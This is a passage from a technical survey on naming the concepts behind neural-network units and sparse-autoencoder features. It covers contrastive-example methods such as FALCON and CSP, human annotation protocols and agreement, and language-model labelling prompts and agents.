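Clustering has a more basic weakness. The embeddings describe what a whole excerpt is about, but the unit may respond to something unrelated to that topic. If a unit responds to dates, its excerpts might fall into clusters for football, cooking and politics. A careful annotator would notice the bracketed dates in all of them, but someone who looked only at the topics would conclude that the unit has several concepts. Five clusters will also be too few for some units. In a small check, one of the study's own researchers agreed with the model on how varied a unit's clusters were but sometimes named them differently.

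Linear Explanations, a method from Oikarinen and colleagues, fits a weighted sum of concepts to a unit's activations instead of sorting the examples. This gives a label such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". Unlike a list of cluster labels, the weights show which concept matters more. But the method can only choose from the concepts it starts with.

*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) looks instead at which units are active together. In the image model DINO, the images that most strongly activated one unit included both mushrooms and water towers. Images that strongly activated two units at once had much more in common, and some of these pairs got precise labels such as "coral fungus". By the paper's criteria, fewer than 20% of units could be explained individually, and pairs covered much more of the model. The difficulty is that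 a layer of 2,048 units has about 2.1 million pairs.

### Contrastive examples

If every cat in a unit's top images is sitting in a carton, the images can't show whether the unit responds to cats or to cartons, however many there are. If a photograph of a cat without a carton barely activates the unit, "cat" is probably the wrong label.

A contrastive example is an input that resembles a reference example but activates the unit only weakly. The minimally activating images in the two-choice tasks of earlier studies are different, because they may have nothing in common with the images that activate the unit most. For example, a picture of a bridge that doesn't activate the unit doesn't help decide whether the label should be "cat" or "carton".

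Kalibhat and colleagues built contrastive examples into FALCON, a method for labelling units in image models. FALCON crops the images that activate a unit most strongly and uses CLIP to search 400 million captions for the five that best fit each crop. It then scores each word by how well the captions containing it fit, averaged over all the images.

For one unit, the top images showed komondors, a breed of dog with a white, corded coat. The two words with the highest scores were "white" (0.37) and "dog" (0.30), followed by "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". To see which words were specific to the unit, FALCON searched for images $x$ that satisfy two conditions:

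$$h_i(x) < \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_{-i}(x) \cdot \bar{h}_{-i} \ge \beta$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the activation of the unit being labelled, and ε is its average over the dataset. $h_{-i}(x)$ lists the activations of all the other units in the layer, and $\bar{h}_{-i}$ is the average of that list over the top images. The threshold β is 0.7. The images that pass therefore have activations similar to those of the top images across the rest of the layer, but differ in the unit being labelled.

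In this case, the images showed other white dogs. FALCON also extracted words from these images and deleted "dog" and "white" from the unit's list, leaving "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded".

FALCON drops a word entirely as soon as it turns up among the contrastive images, even if the word is part of the right answer. This is a drawback for a unit that responds to white dogs more than to other white animals, because its label should include "dog". The method also depends on thresholds that may need adjusting for each model and dataset.

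### Removing what the examples share

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, replace deletion with subtraction. Their method, CSP, starts with a unit's top images and finds a contrastive partner for each one. For the *k*-th top image $x_k^+$, the partner is

$$x_k^- = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{X},\; a(x) < \mu} \langle \phi(x_k^+), \phi(x) \rangle$$

Here $a(x)$ is the unit's activation and μ is its mean over the probing dataset $\mathcal{X}$. The function φ turns an image into a CLIP embedding of length 1, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is larger for more similar images. The rule picks the most similar image among those that activate the unit less than average.

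CSP then subtracts from each top image's embedding the part that lies in the direction of its partner:

$$v_k(\gamma) = \phi(x_k^+) - \gamma \, \langle \phi(x_k^+), \phi(x_k^-) \rangle \, \phi(x_k^-)$$

The strength γ runs from 0, which subtracts nothing, to 1, which removes the shared direction completely. CSP adds up the results for all the pairs, giving more weight to images that activate the unit more. CLIP can also embed text, so CSP embeds every candidate label and picks the one whose embedding has the highest dot product with this sum.

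The cat in the carton shows how this works. Let "carton" and "cat" be two perpendicular directions of length 1, and let the top image have the embedding

$$\phi(x^+) = 0.6 \cdot \text{carton} + 0.8 \cdot \text{cat}$$

The cat takes up more of the picture, so it has the larger share. The partner is a photograph of a cat alone, whose embedding is "cat". The dot product of the two embeddings is 0.8, so CSP subtracts 0.8γ from the "cat" part.

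| Strength γ | What remains | Score for "carton" | Score for "cat" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6·carton + 0.8·cat | 0.6 | 0.8 | cat |
| 0.5 | 0.6·carton + 0.4·cat | 0.6 | 0.4 | carton |
| 1 | 0.6·carton | 0.6 | 0 | carton |

"Carton" wins as soon as γ is above 0.25, so full subtraction isn't necessary here. The directions for real concepts are rarely exactly perpendicular. If the directions for "carton" and "cat" overlap a little, subtracting "cat" also removes some of "carton", and a larger γ removes more.

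CSP can also choose the wrong label in this example. Suppose the unit responds to cats in cartons, but not to cats or cartons alone. The most similar weakly activating image may still be a cat without a carton, in which case CSP would remove the cat and wrongly choose "carton". Adding an empty carton as a second contrastive example would reveal the mistake, but the selection rule picks only one partner for each image.

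### Results on ordinary photographs

Bouanani and colleagues first tested whether contrastive examples help a model suggest labels. For each of 200 SAE features from a CLIP model, they gave vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, a grid of nine top images. In the contrastive condition, they also gave the models the nine partner images and asked them to name what appeared only in the first grid.

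Each model suggested three labels per feature, or 600 in total. On average, 529 of these were distinct with contrastive examples and 390 without them, so fewer labels were generic repeats, though distinct labels can still be wrong. Labels suggested with contrastive examples also predicted the features' activations better for all but one of the models tested. One feature's top images showed women in various settings, while the contrastive images paired with them mostly showed men. When the models saw both grids, their labels consistently focused on women.

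The researchers then tested CSP on 200 units from each of two ResNets and two SAEs. They used the top 30 images for each unit and chose labels from the class names of ImageNet-21k, with and without the models' suggestions. To check a label, they generated pictures of it and measured how strongly the pictures activated the unit, as a share of the unit's highest activation in the probing dataset.

CSP at full strength scored 14.02% higher on this measure than SemanticLens, which compares labels with the average embedding of the top images, and 6.00% higher than CLIP-Dissect, another method based on CLIP. These are relative gains. The average was about 38% of the highest activation with SemanticLens and about 43% with CSP. Four of the five CSP researchers had also worked on SemanticLens.

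The method of subtraction mattered a lot. For ResNet-50, SemanticLens reached 28.2% and CSP 34.4%. A simpler method, which subtracts a label's score on the contrastive images from its score on the top images, reached only 29.6%.

CSP also found a better label for a feature whose top images almost all contained spiders. Other methods chose labels such as "garden spider", but pictures of spiders hardly activated the feature. The contrastive images contained spiders and insects without webs, and CSP chose "spider web". The fifth-strongest image supports this label because it shows a web with no spider.

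Full subtraction sometimes removes too much. SemanticLens correctly labelled one feature "elephant". The contrastive images showed other animals from the same surroundings, so CSP removed most of what elephants have in common with other animals. The best-fitting label was then "elephant_tree", a plant. At half strength, CSP chose "african_elephant".

CSP didn't score best on every measure. Linear Explanations, which uses a unit's whole range of activations, predicted activations across a large set of real photographs better than CSP did. Even with contrastive examples, CSP takes its evidence from the top 30 images, so weaker activations still need to be examined.

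### A test on skin images

Contrastive examples should be especially useful in medicine, where images often look alike and small differences matter. Bouanani and colleagues tested this on about 25,000 close-up photographs of skin lesions. They labelled 64 SAE features from a CLIP model trained for skin images, using 16 top images and 16 partners per feature. They had no image generator suited to this domain, so they tested the labels on real images. A second skin model scored how well a label fitted each image, and they measured how well those scores predicted the feature's activation.

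The table gives the correlations, in percent, for three sets of candidate labels. The basic set contains eight diagnoses. The other two add labels suggested by GPT-5.2, in one case from the top images alone and in the other from the top images and their partners.

| Method | Eight diagnoses | Plus suggestions from top images | Plus suggestions from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 21.5 | 22.8 | 22.9 |
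| SemanticLens | 18.3 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| CSP, full strength | 12.2 | 18.1 | 21.6 |
| CSP, half strength | 16.7 | 21.6 | 25.3 |

CSP at full strength did worst of these methods when the only choices were the eight diagnoses. The top images and their partners had an average similarity of 0.96, so full subtraction removed nearly everything. For a pair with that similarity, the remainder has a length of √(1 − 0.96²), or 0.28, compared with 1 before subtraction, and a small error in the embeddings can easily outweigh it. At half strength, the remaining length is about 0.56.

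CSP at half strength had the highest correlation, at 25.3%, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was only about as large as the uncertainty in either number. Basing the suggestions on both sets of images, rather than on the top images alone, had a clearer benefit. Every method did better, although the difference for CLIP-Dissect was negligible.

For one feature, several methods chose "trichoscopic close-up", an imaging technique for hair and scalp. The contrastive images were made with the same technique, so the technique couldn't explain why the feature was active. CSP chose "longitudinal nail streaks", a more plausible concept for a medical model, but no dermatologist judged the labels in this study.

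A small or specialized dataset may also contain no good partner for a top image. The most similar weakly activating image may differ from it in many ways, or hardly at all. And CLIP can't pick out a useful partner by a property it doesn't represent. In the skin test, a researcher can check for nearly identical pairs by computing the similarity of each pair before choosing any labels, and use a lower γ if the pairs are too similar.

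## How people name a concept from its examples

Once a researcher has chosen the examples and marked the part that matters in each, an annotator looks at them and writes a name. This takes a few seconds for twelve patches of animal fur. Most sets are less uniform, and the name then depends on who the annotator is, what they can see and which answers they can give.

### What an annotator sees and does

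The annotator usually sees a grid of cropped or masked examples for one unit. Some researchers add a second grid showing contrastive examples or the inputs that activate the unit least. For text, the annotator reads short passages with the active tokens marked.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a fuller display. For each SAE feature, the display shows how often the feature is active, an error rate, a histogram of activations, the classifier's most likely classes and the top example. This much information takes some learning, and the researchers began each participant's two-hour video call with a tutorial and practice questions.

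The answer form matters as much as the display. Suppose a unit's twelve examples show nine bicycle wheels, two clock faces and a beach. If the form has only a text box, the annotator will probably type "wheel", and the researcher won't learn about the clocks or the beach. A better form lets the annotator reject the beach as an outlier, then either name the wheels and clocks separately or give both a wider name, such as "lines radiating from a centre". An annotator who sees no theme should be able to leave the unit unnamed, which keeps guesses out of the results.

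Annotators can write the name as free text or choose it from a list. Free text lets them name concepts that nobody expected, but someone later has to work out that "sofa" and "couch" are the same answer. A list makes answers easy to compare, but annotators can't report anything that isn't on it.

Many forms also include a confidence rating. The rating can help a researcher decide which names to check first, but it isn't evidence that a name is right. In Colin and colleagues' study, people were most confident about the model whose features they located least accurately.

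### An early crowd protocol

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, compared two image networks with the same architecture, one trained to classify objects and the other to classify scenes, such as kitchens and bookstores. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to identify what the units responded to. The researchers expected untrained people writing in their own words to give less biased names than a fixed list would.

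The researchers first had to locate the concept in each image. They covered a small square of the image, recorded how much the unit's activation changed, and repeated this at about 5,000 positions. They combined the results for a unit's top images to find the size of the region the unit actually responds to. In the last convolutional stage, this region was about 72 pixels across, compared with a theoretical 195. They then used these regions to mask the images.

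Each worker saw the 60 masked images that activated a unit most strongly, and did three things:

1. Write the theme that the images share, such as "car", "blue" or "vertical lines".
2. Mark the images that don't fit the theme.
3. Assign the theme to one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes.

The researchers also included three images with strongly negative scores. Workers had to mark these as not fitting before they could submit their answers, which caught people who were clicking without looking.

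A unit's precision was the percentage of the 60 images that fitted its name, so if a worker rejected 9, the precision was 85%. About 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%, and the researchers used only those to compare the layers. Early layers had more units for colours and simple elements, and later layers had more for objects and scenes. The scene network had more object units than the object network, although nobody had given it labels for objects.

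This measure is biased towards broad names because the same worker chooses the name and judges how well it fits. Suppose 42 of the 60 images show lamps and the rest show other household objects. A worker who writes "lamp" and rejects the other 18 images gives the unit a precision of 70%, which is below the threshold. If the worker writes "household object" instead and rejects nothing, the precision is 100%.

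### Sorting first, naming afterwards

Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, asked annotators to sort the examples before naming them. They cite earlier work in which people labelled more efficiently and more consistently when they could compare many items at once.

Their network classified birds using a layer of 4,096 features. That was too many to name, so for each species the researchers trained a small additional network that reproduced the species' score from five features. For each photograph, they kept the smallest set of features that supplied at least 90% of the evidence for the species, usually two or three, and made a heatmap for each feature.

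Each annotator saw all the heatmaps for one species on one screen, with the five features mixed together. They could group heatmaps, name and merge the groups, discard heatmaps that looked like noise, and leave others unsorted. Unlike in the crowd protocol, annotators named groups of heatmaps rather than units, so a single feature could end up with several names.

Five annotators tried to name the heatmaps for 12 species. In the 2019 version of the study by Hamidi-Haines and colleagues, they left roughly 20–40% of the heatmaps unnamed for most species. They could name at least one heatmap for the great majority of photographs, but most annotators named every heatmap for fewer than half. One feature usually dominated the network's decision, and the weaker ones often produced heatmaps that nobody could interpret. Some unnamed heatmaps highlighted the edge of the picture or an unclear patch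 of background. Others made sense to the annotator but had too few similar heatmaps to form a group.

For most heatmaps, either all five annotators gave a name or none did. This suggests that missing names depend more on the heatmap than on any one annotator's patience. A unit that five people independently decline to name may be responding to something accidental.

### How far annotators agree

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues also measured how similarly two people sorted the same heatmaps. On average, the heatmaps that both people named made up 79% of those that either named. The researchers then paired each group from one annotator with at most one group from the other, choosing the pairs that shared the most heatmaps:

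$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{heatmaps in paired groups}}{\text{heatmaps that both people named}}$$

In one comparison, both people had named the same 56 heatmaps. One person's "wing" group shared 23 heatmaps with the other's "open wing" group. Their "eye" groups shared 12, and "beak" shared 7 with "nose". These pairs cover 42 of the 56 heatmaps, so the agreement was 75%. Agreement averaged 78% over all species and pairs of annotators, and rose to 91% when a group could match several of the other person's groups, as when "head" covers both "eye" and "beak".

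This calculation ignores the names. It counts "wing" and "open wing" as a match, although only "wing" applies to a bird with folded wings.

When annotators choose from a few fixed answers, they will sometimes agree by luck. The usual correction is kappa, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators labelled 40 SAE features "equivalent", "shift" or "break" to describe how the concept that activates each feature relates to its effect on the output. They agreed on 70% of the features, with a kappa of 0.576, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 29% agreement. Kappa was higher, at 0.841, when they rated how plausible a finished interpretation was on a five-point scale. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second gives partial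 credit for near misses, such as a 4 and a 5.

For *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), two graduate students in computational linguistics sorted 500 language-model features into five types: semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction and other. They disagreed on 14% of the features, and would probably have disagreed more often if they had needed to write exact names. Each student spent about 40 hours on the task, or nearly five minutes per feature. At that rate, one person would need about 18 working years to sort the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Checking a finished label is much quicker. Crowd workers in *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) took around 15 seconds per judgement.

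Disagreement is hard even to measure when people answer in free text. In *What do You Mean?*, Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) showed crowd workers one image at a time, with a heatmap of the pixels that mattered to a classifier. The workers drew boxes around the highlighted things and typed a noun and adjectives for each, such as "cross" and "blue". Three workers annotated each set of ten images, which took them 28 minutes on average.

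A program then corrected the spelling and grouped words with similar meanings. It sensibly merged "tooth" with "teeth" and "belly" with "stomach". But it also grouped a lobster's "antenna" with words about network equipment, because it compared the words without their context.

The researchers annotated the images themselves and compared their concepts with the crowd's. At the finest level of detail, 48% of the crowd's significant concepts matched one of the researchers', and the crowd found 61% of the researchers' concepts. These figures are low mostly because the two groups used different words, such as "shellfish" for the researchers and "oyster" or "shrimp" for the workers. Anyone who compares names by matching words should read a sample of the mismatches before concluding that the annotators saw different things.

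### Names that are too broad or too narrow

Balayn and colleagues tested how much detail a name needs, using a classifier for lobsters, great white sharks and tench (a freshwater fish). With the broadest names, such as "lobster" and "background", they could tell that the classifier used the background but not whether this was a problem. More specific names included "lobster claw", "blue water" and "human body part". At the finest level, the human body part most associated with tench was the face, presumably because many photographs show an angler holding the fish. Someone could correct this association by changing the training images.

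They recommend medium detail for a general check of a model and fine detail for correcting it. A researcher who is unsure is safer asking for fine detail, because they can later merge "oyster" and "shrimp" into "shellfish" but can't recover them from it.

People don't reliably notice when a name is too broad. In a user study for *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), participants rated whether labels matched the images' level of detail. The label "bird" sometimes got high ratings even when most of the images showed only heads or only wings. "Bird" accurately describes a bird's wing, which may be why it seemed acceptable. But as a label for a wing detector, it wrongly predicts a strong activation for a close-up of a bird's head.

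A broad name can also hide differences between units. Zhou and colleagues found six units for lamps in the scene network, each responding to a different type of lamp. The name "lamp" is correct for all six, so it doesn't distinguish them.

A name that is too narrow usually comes from examples that share more than the concept. If every wheel in the grid belongs to a bicycle, "bicycle wheel" is a natural name even for a unit that responds to any wheel. Annotators can be asked to also predict something absent from the examples that should activate the unit, and something similar that shouldn't, so that they consider both what the concept includes and what it excludes. For a unit named "wheel", the answers "a cartwheel" and "a dinner plate" would clarify what the annotator means much more exactly than the name alone.

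### Naming a concept and predicting activations

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether people who can name a unit can also predict when it activates. They chose two SAE features from an image model. In photographs of birds, one responded to tree branches and the other to water.

For each feature, participants saw five of the images that activated it most. A grid divided each image into 16 squares, each marked as low, medium or high activation. Participants described the concept in their own words. They then saw ten new images, five that activated the feature strongly and five random ones, and predicted the activation level in every square. The researchers scored each participant by the correlation between these predictions and the real activations.

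Most participants found the right concepts. Their answers included "tree branches" and "water, soft shapes", though one person thought a feature might relate to the bird's habitat or its size. Predicting the activations was harder. The average correlation was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, and participants varied widely, especially for water. One participant could see how low-activation squares differed from medium ones, but not how medium differed from high. A language model that read captions of the squares instead of seeing the images scored 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water.

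Some of the random images didn't activate the feature at all. Seven participants recognized all or nearly all of these, and the researchers noticed that those seven had written more detailed descriptions. This fits the advice to ask for fine detail, although those participants may just have been more careful at both tasks.

The study was very small, with 16 participants and two features. It began with 21 people, but the researchers removed those whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, so the scores are likely to be higher than an unselected group would get. Both features were also among the most active in the SAE and had everyday names. Participants took 25 minutes on average to do the two, which helps explain why the study didn't include more features.

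### Recognizing a cue without naming it

Examples can be useful even when people don't have to name a concept. In the black-border study by Achtibat and colleagues, participants only had to judge whether the border had influenced a classifier's prediction. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five explanation methods.

Participants were right 81% of the time with heatmaps and reference examples, 64% with Grad-CAM and 52% with integrated gradients, when cases with and without an influence are weighted equally. The researchers write that they chose a group size of 25 to make the differences statistically significant, so the size of the gap is better evidence than the significance test.

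With every method, people were better at detecting an influence than at ruling one out. Even with reference examples, they said the border had an effect in 27% of the cases where it had none. People seem inclined to find a suspicious cue once they have heard about it.

Participants rated single detailed heatmaps the clearest and reference examples the least clear. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that the reference examples gave people more to take in and may have overwhelmed some of them. If so, annotators may prefer a simpler display even if it helps them less.

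The study is good evidence that examples and heatmaps together help people check for a cue they already suspect. It is weak evidence about how people name a concept, because someone who would have called the examples "picture frames" or "dark photographs" could still have answered correctly. The researchers suggest that future work test cues participants don't know about.

### How many concepts people can handle

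Lists of concepts are often too long for a person to use. Network Dissection, for example, uses a list of 1,197. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested much shorter lists with 125 people from Mechanical Turk. Participants marked each concept on a list as present or absent in photographs of scenes. They also saw how the concepts counted towards four possible classes, and guessed which class a model had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

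| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognized | Median time per image | Correct guesses of the model's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

People spent more time on longer lists but less on each concept, about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32. They also missed more of the concepts that were present. With example images instead of lists, people made nearly as many correct guesses in much less time.

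When participants could choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6% preferred 64. The researchers recommend a maximum of 32. This limit partly reflects what participants preferred, since recognition was already worse with 16 concepts than with 8, and the researchers didn't test recognition with more than 32.

This is a reason not to give annotators a long list of candidate names. One could ask for free text first and then offer a few close matches from the list. It also limits how people can use finished labels. Even if every unit in a layer of 512 channels had a correct name, there would be too many names to read for a single prediction, so someone has to select the few that matter.

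### Patterns that annotators bring with them

People tend to find an answer when asked what a set of pictures has in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw a theme in 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences, and some annotators reported far more themes than others. Zhou and colleagues' three planted images wouldn't detect this, because they test whether workers are paying attention, and attentive workers can still see patterns that are coincidental.

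A better control is to mix in sets of random examples without telling the annotators which sets are random. Suppose two people each label 200 units and 40 random sets. If one names 4 of the random sets and the other names 20, the second person's names need more checking. Top examples from random directions wouldn't work here, because they often share a theme.

Annotators also need to know that "no clear theme" is an acceptable answer. Chiaburu and colleagues removed people who answered "I don't know" because they wanted to measure how well people use a concept they have found. In a labelling project, however, that answer is a result, and deleting it would make the units look more interpretable than they are. Paying workers only for the units they name causes the same problem.

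Annotators name concepts better if they work separately before comparing answers and don't know which class the examples came from. Someone who knows that a unit matters for the "ambulance" class will look for sirens and red crosses.

### When the annotator needs to be an expert

In Borowski and colleagues' experiments, experts on image networks were no better than lay people at matching images to a unit. Naming a unit is different because it requires words for what one sees. Knowledge of the images' subject, not of neural networks, helps people find those words.

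Achtibat and colleagues note that the examples for their bird classifier can be difficult to interpret for someone who isn't an ornithologist. In Hamidi-Haines and colleagues' study, for example, the annotators' names reduced the explanation to the single word "eye" for over 88% of the photographs of black-capped vireos. The classifier may be using too little of the bird, or it may be using the white, spectacle-like markings around the species' eyes, which a birdwatcher would also look for. "White eye markings" would be a more informative name, but the annotator would have to know that the markings matter.

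Some of this knowledge is easy to look up. Balayn and colleagues encouraged their workers to search for the proper terms, and some wrote "caudal fin" and "dorsal fin" where the researchers had written only "fin".

Looking up words is less likely to be enough in medicine. For a close-up of a mole, a lay annotator might write "brown mesh". A dermatologist would recognize a pigment network and could judge whether it looked regular or irregular, which matters for diagnosing melanoma. Nobody can tell from the name "brown mesh" alone whether the model has learned something medically sensible.

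Experts may write a diagnosis, such as "melanoma", when the unit responds to any dark patch with a ragged edge. They may also overlook a ruler or an ink mark at the side of the picture because they have learned to ignore such things, although a model might use these accidental cues. It makes sense for a lay annotator to describe what is visible in the examples, and for a specialist then to decide whether it corresponds to a medical concept and whether the model should rely on it. At least two specialists should label some of the same units, so that their disagreement can be measured.

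## How models propose labels from examples

The two students who sorted language-model features into five types needed nearly five minutes per feature. At that rate, one person would need more than ten working years to sort the features in a single SAE of the kind that Meng and colleagues study, which has about 262,000 features for one layer of one model. Language models therefore now do much of the labelling. When Jiang and colleagues started analysing text with an SAE of 65,536 features, 61,521 already had a description.

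Naming a concept involves proposing candidate labels and choosing among them. A person looking at a grid of wheels does both without noticing, but most software does only one. A program that chooses from a list can't return a label that isn't on it. A language model that proposes a label can write anything, but it doesn't have to compare its answer with the alternatives.

### Choosing from a list

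Network Dissection needs a way to mark where each concept on its list appears in an image. CLIP-Dissect, from 2022, replaced the marked regions with CLIP's ratings of how well each candidate label fits each image in the probing dataset. It picks the label whose ratings best match the unit's activations. Adding a concept to the list then only requires typing a word.

Dreyer and colleagues point out a weakness in matching by whole images. A unit for noses and a unit for eyes both activate on photographs of faces, so their activations look almost the same although their concepts differ. SemanticLens, which they published in January 2025, compares labels with cropped examples instead:

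1. Take the 30 images that activate unit *k* most, and crop each one to the region that a heatmap marks.
2. Turn each crop $x_i$ into an embedding $\phi(x_i)$ with a CLIP-type model.
3. Average the embeddings to get a single embedding $\vartheta_k$ for the unit.
4. Put each candidate label *t* into a few templates, such as "a …" and "an image of a close-up of …", and average their embeddings to get $\vartheta_t$.
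5. Measure how similar each label is to the unit, and subtract the similarity of the same templates with nothing filled in.
6. Give the unit the label with the highest score, or no label if that score is below 0.025.

Steps 3 and 5 use these formulas:

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30} \phi(x_i)$$

$$s(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}, \qquad a_k(t) = s(\vartheta_t, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_\varnothing, \vartheta_k)$$

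Here *s* is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. $\vartheta_\varnothing$ is the embedding of the empty templates.

Averaging reduces the influence of background details that differ from crop to crop. In the ResNets that Dreyer and colleagues tested, labels stopped improving at about 20 examples.

The empty templates are needed because a phrase like "an image of a close-up" has some similarity to almost any photograph. For a single unit, subtracting this baseline lowers every label's score by the same amount, so it can't change which label comes first. But it does affect whether the winning label passes the threshold. It also matters in a search, where the text is fixed and the method ranks units. Suppose someone searches for "watermark" and two units have these similarities:

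| Unit | Similarity to "watermark" | Similarity to the empty templates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Unit A has the higher similarity, but nearly all of it comes from the templates. After the subtraction, B ranks first and A falls below the threshold.

In a ResNet-50, a search for "person" found a neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin. The query can also be a picture. A search for watermarks found neurons that respond to text laid over images. Achtibat and colleagues had discovered a similar unit, filter 361, by examining one odd photograph of a safe. A search finds such units directly, but someone still has to think of searching for watermarks.

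Dreyer and colleagues tested the labels on five image classifiers by generating pictures of each label and measuring how strongly the pictures activated the unit. With 531 labels for everyday objects and their parts, SemanticLens scored highest in four of the five networks. With a more varied list of 1,344 labels, it scored below CLIP-Dissect in all five. The wording of the template mattered about as much as the choice of method. Writing "a photograph of a …" before each label raised SemanticLens's average score from 0.497 to 0.542, on a scale from 0 to 1. CLIP-Dissect's best average was 0.588.

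Averaging can produce a wrong label when a unit responds to two concepts. Suppose half of a unit's crops show cats and half show cars, and the embeddings of "cat" and "car" are perpendicular. The average has a similarity of 0.71 to each word, but a similarity of 1 to any label whose embedding lies halfway between them. "Cat in a car" might be such a label, and the method would choose it even though no crop shows a cat in a car. Clustering the crops first and averaging within each cluster would avoid this.

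A list can also be too coarse to tell units apart. In the last layer of the ResNet-50, "dog" was the best label for 146 of the 2,048 neurons.

With SemanticLens, people still write the list, set the threshold and look at the units that end up without a label. Those units can reveal concepts that nobody thought to list. For example, the unlabelled neurons that mattered for the class "Ox" included detectors for palm trees and watermarks. A vision-language model can also extend the list, as in experiments by Bouanani and colleagues.

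### What a labelling prompt contains

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to propose labels for single neurons in GPT-2. It read a few texts along with a neuron's activations on them and wrote a short description. A model then tried to predict the neuron's activations on other texts from that description alone. Bricken and colleagues soon applied the same procedure to SAE features.

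The outline has hardly changed since, but prompts differ in which texts they contain. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) sort documents into bands by the feature's highest activation in each, add a band of documents in which the feature is inactive, and sample from all the bands. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, Shin and Kim (2026) use only the sentences with the highest activations.

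| | Active texts | Inactive texts | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 10 random phrases that activate the feature | 10 random phrases | A label |
| Dugan and colleagues | Snippets from every band | Yes, from the inactive band (10 snippets in all) | A description of at most 20 words |
| Shin and Kim | The top 10 sentences (20 in the printed prompt), with their activations | None | A label of three or four words, a description and a category, or "Unlabelable" |

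A prompt that combines these elements might look like this:

> Describe in at most 20 words what activates this feature. Marks like «these» surround the tokens where it is clearly active.
>
> Strong: The tenant «shall» pay the rent on the first day of each month.
>
> Strong: The supplier «must» deliver the goods within 30 days.
>
> Weak: You should soak the beans overnight.
>
> Inactive: The lease runs for twelve months.
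>
> Inactive: Our train will leave at noon.
>
> If the texts have nothing in common, answer "unlabelable".

Someone who saw only the two strong examples might propose the label "contract terms". The inactive sentence about the lease counts against that label, and the one about the train counts against "auxiliary verbs". The label "words that express an obligation" fits all five texts.

Inactive texts are rarely this helpful. A random phrase is unlikely to mention a lease, so it rules out only very broad labels, whereas contrastive examples rule out more.

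The weak example has no marks because Dugan and colleagues mark only tokens whose activation exceeds 10% of the feature's highest activation in the whole dataset. For prompts that include weak examples, this seems better than Meng and colleagues' threshold, which depends on each window's own peak and so produces marks even where the feature is barely active.

### When there is no common thread

Language models tend to produce an answer when asked for one, so Shin and Kim tell the model to check for a shared pattern before it writes a label. They also instruct it, "Do NOT force a label if the pattern is weak or ambiguous." If the sentences have nothing in common, the model must answer "Unlabelable" and categorize the feature as "Noise" or "Polysemantic".

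This instruction is sensible, but its wording can mislead because the prompt defines an unlabelable feature as one whose sentences describe completely unrelated topics. One feature activates on "His uniform number was 21" and "There were 21 fatalities". The topics are unrelated, but the feature has a clear concept, the number 21, which the model identified correctly. Another feature activates on sentences about the translation software Rosetta and a school called Rosemont Elementary. Its label is "Rosetta & Rose Entities", although the two names seem to share only their first four letters.

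Shin and Kim write that the model found coherent labels for most of the features they selected, but don't give the exact share. They also don't report testing whether the model would decline to label random sentences. Without that control, it is hard to tell how well the instruction works.

People still have to decide what the prompt doesn't cover: which texts to search, how to sample them, when a feature counts as active, and which labels to check. Jiang and colleagues limit the checking by reusing existing descriptions for most features. When they compare two collections of text, they write new labels for the 200 features that differ most between them before drawing conclusions.

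### Agents that test their guesses

An agent can propose a label, test it on new inputs and revise it, which a model given a single prompt cannot do. In the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent (MAIA), from 2024, a vision-language model uses tools that collect a unit's top images, crop them, generate new images and edit existing ones. According to Dreyer and colleagues, MAIA goes through several rounds of guessing and testing before it answers. SAGE, from 2026, does similar work for SAE features in language models.

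For the feature in the sample prompt, an agent could write "It must be raining outside", where "must" expresses a guess rather than an obligation. If the feature activates strongly on this sentence, the label should be about the word "must" and related words, not about obligations. The agent could also write "Tenants are required to pay in advance", which expresses an obligation without any of the marked words. Testing both sentences can distinguish between these explanations, which the original texts could not do.

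An agent needs several rounds of prompts and model runs for each unit, so it makes most sense for units that people intend to rely on. It also tests only the alternative labels it comes up with, so people can help by suggesting others, particularly in specialist fields such as medicine.

### Labels without a search for examples

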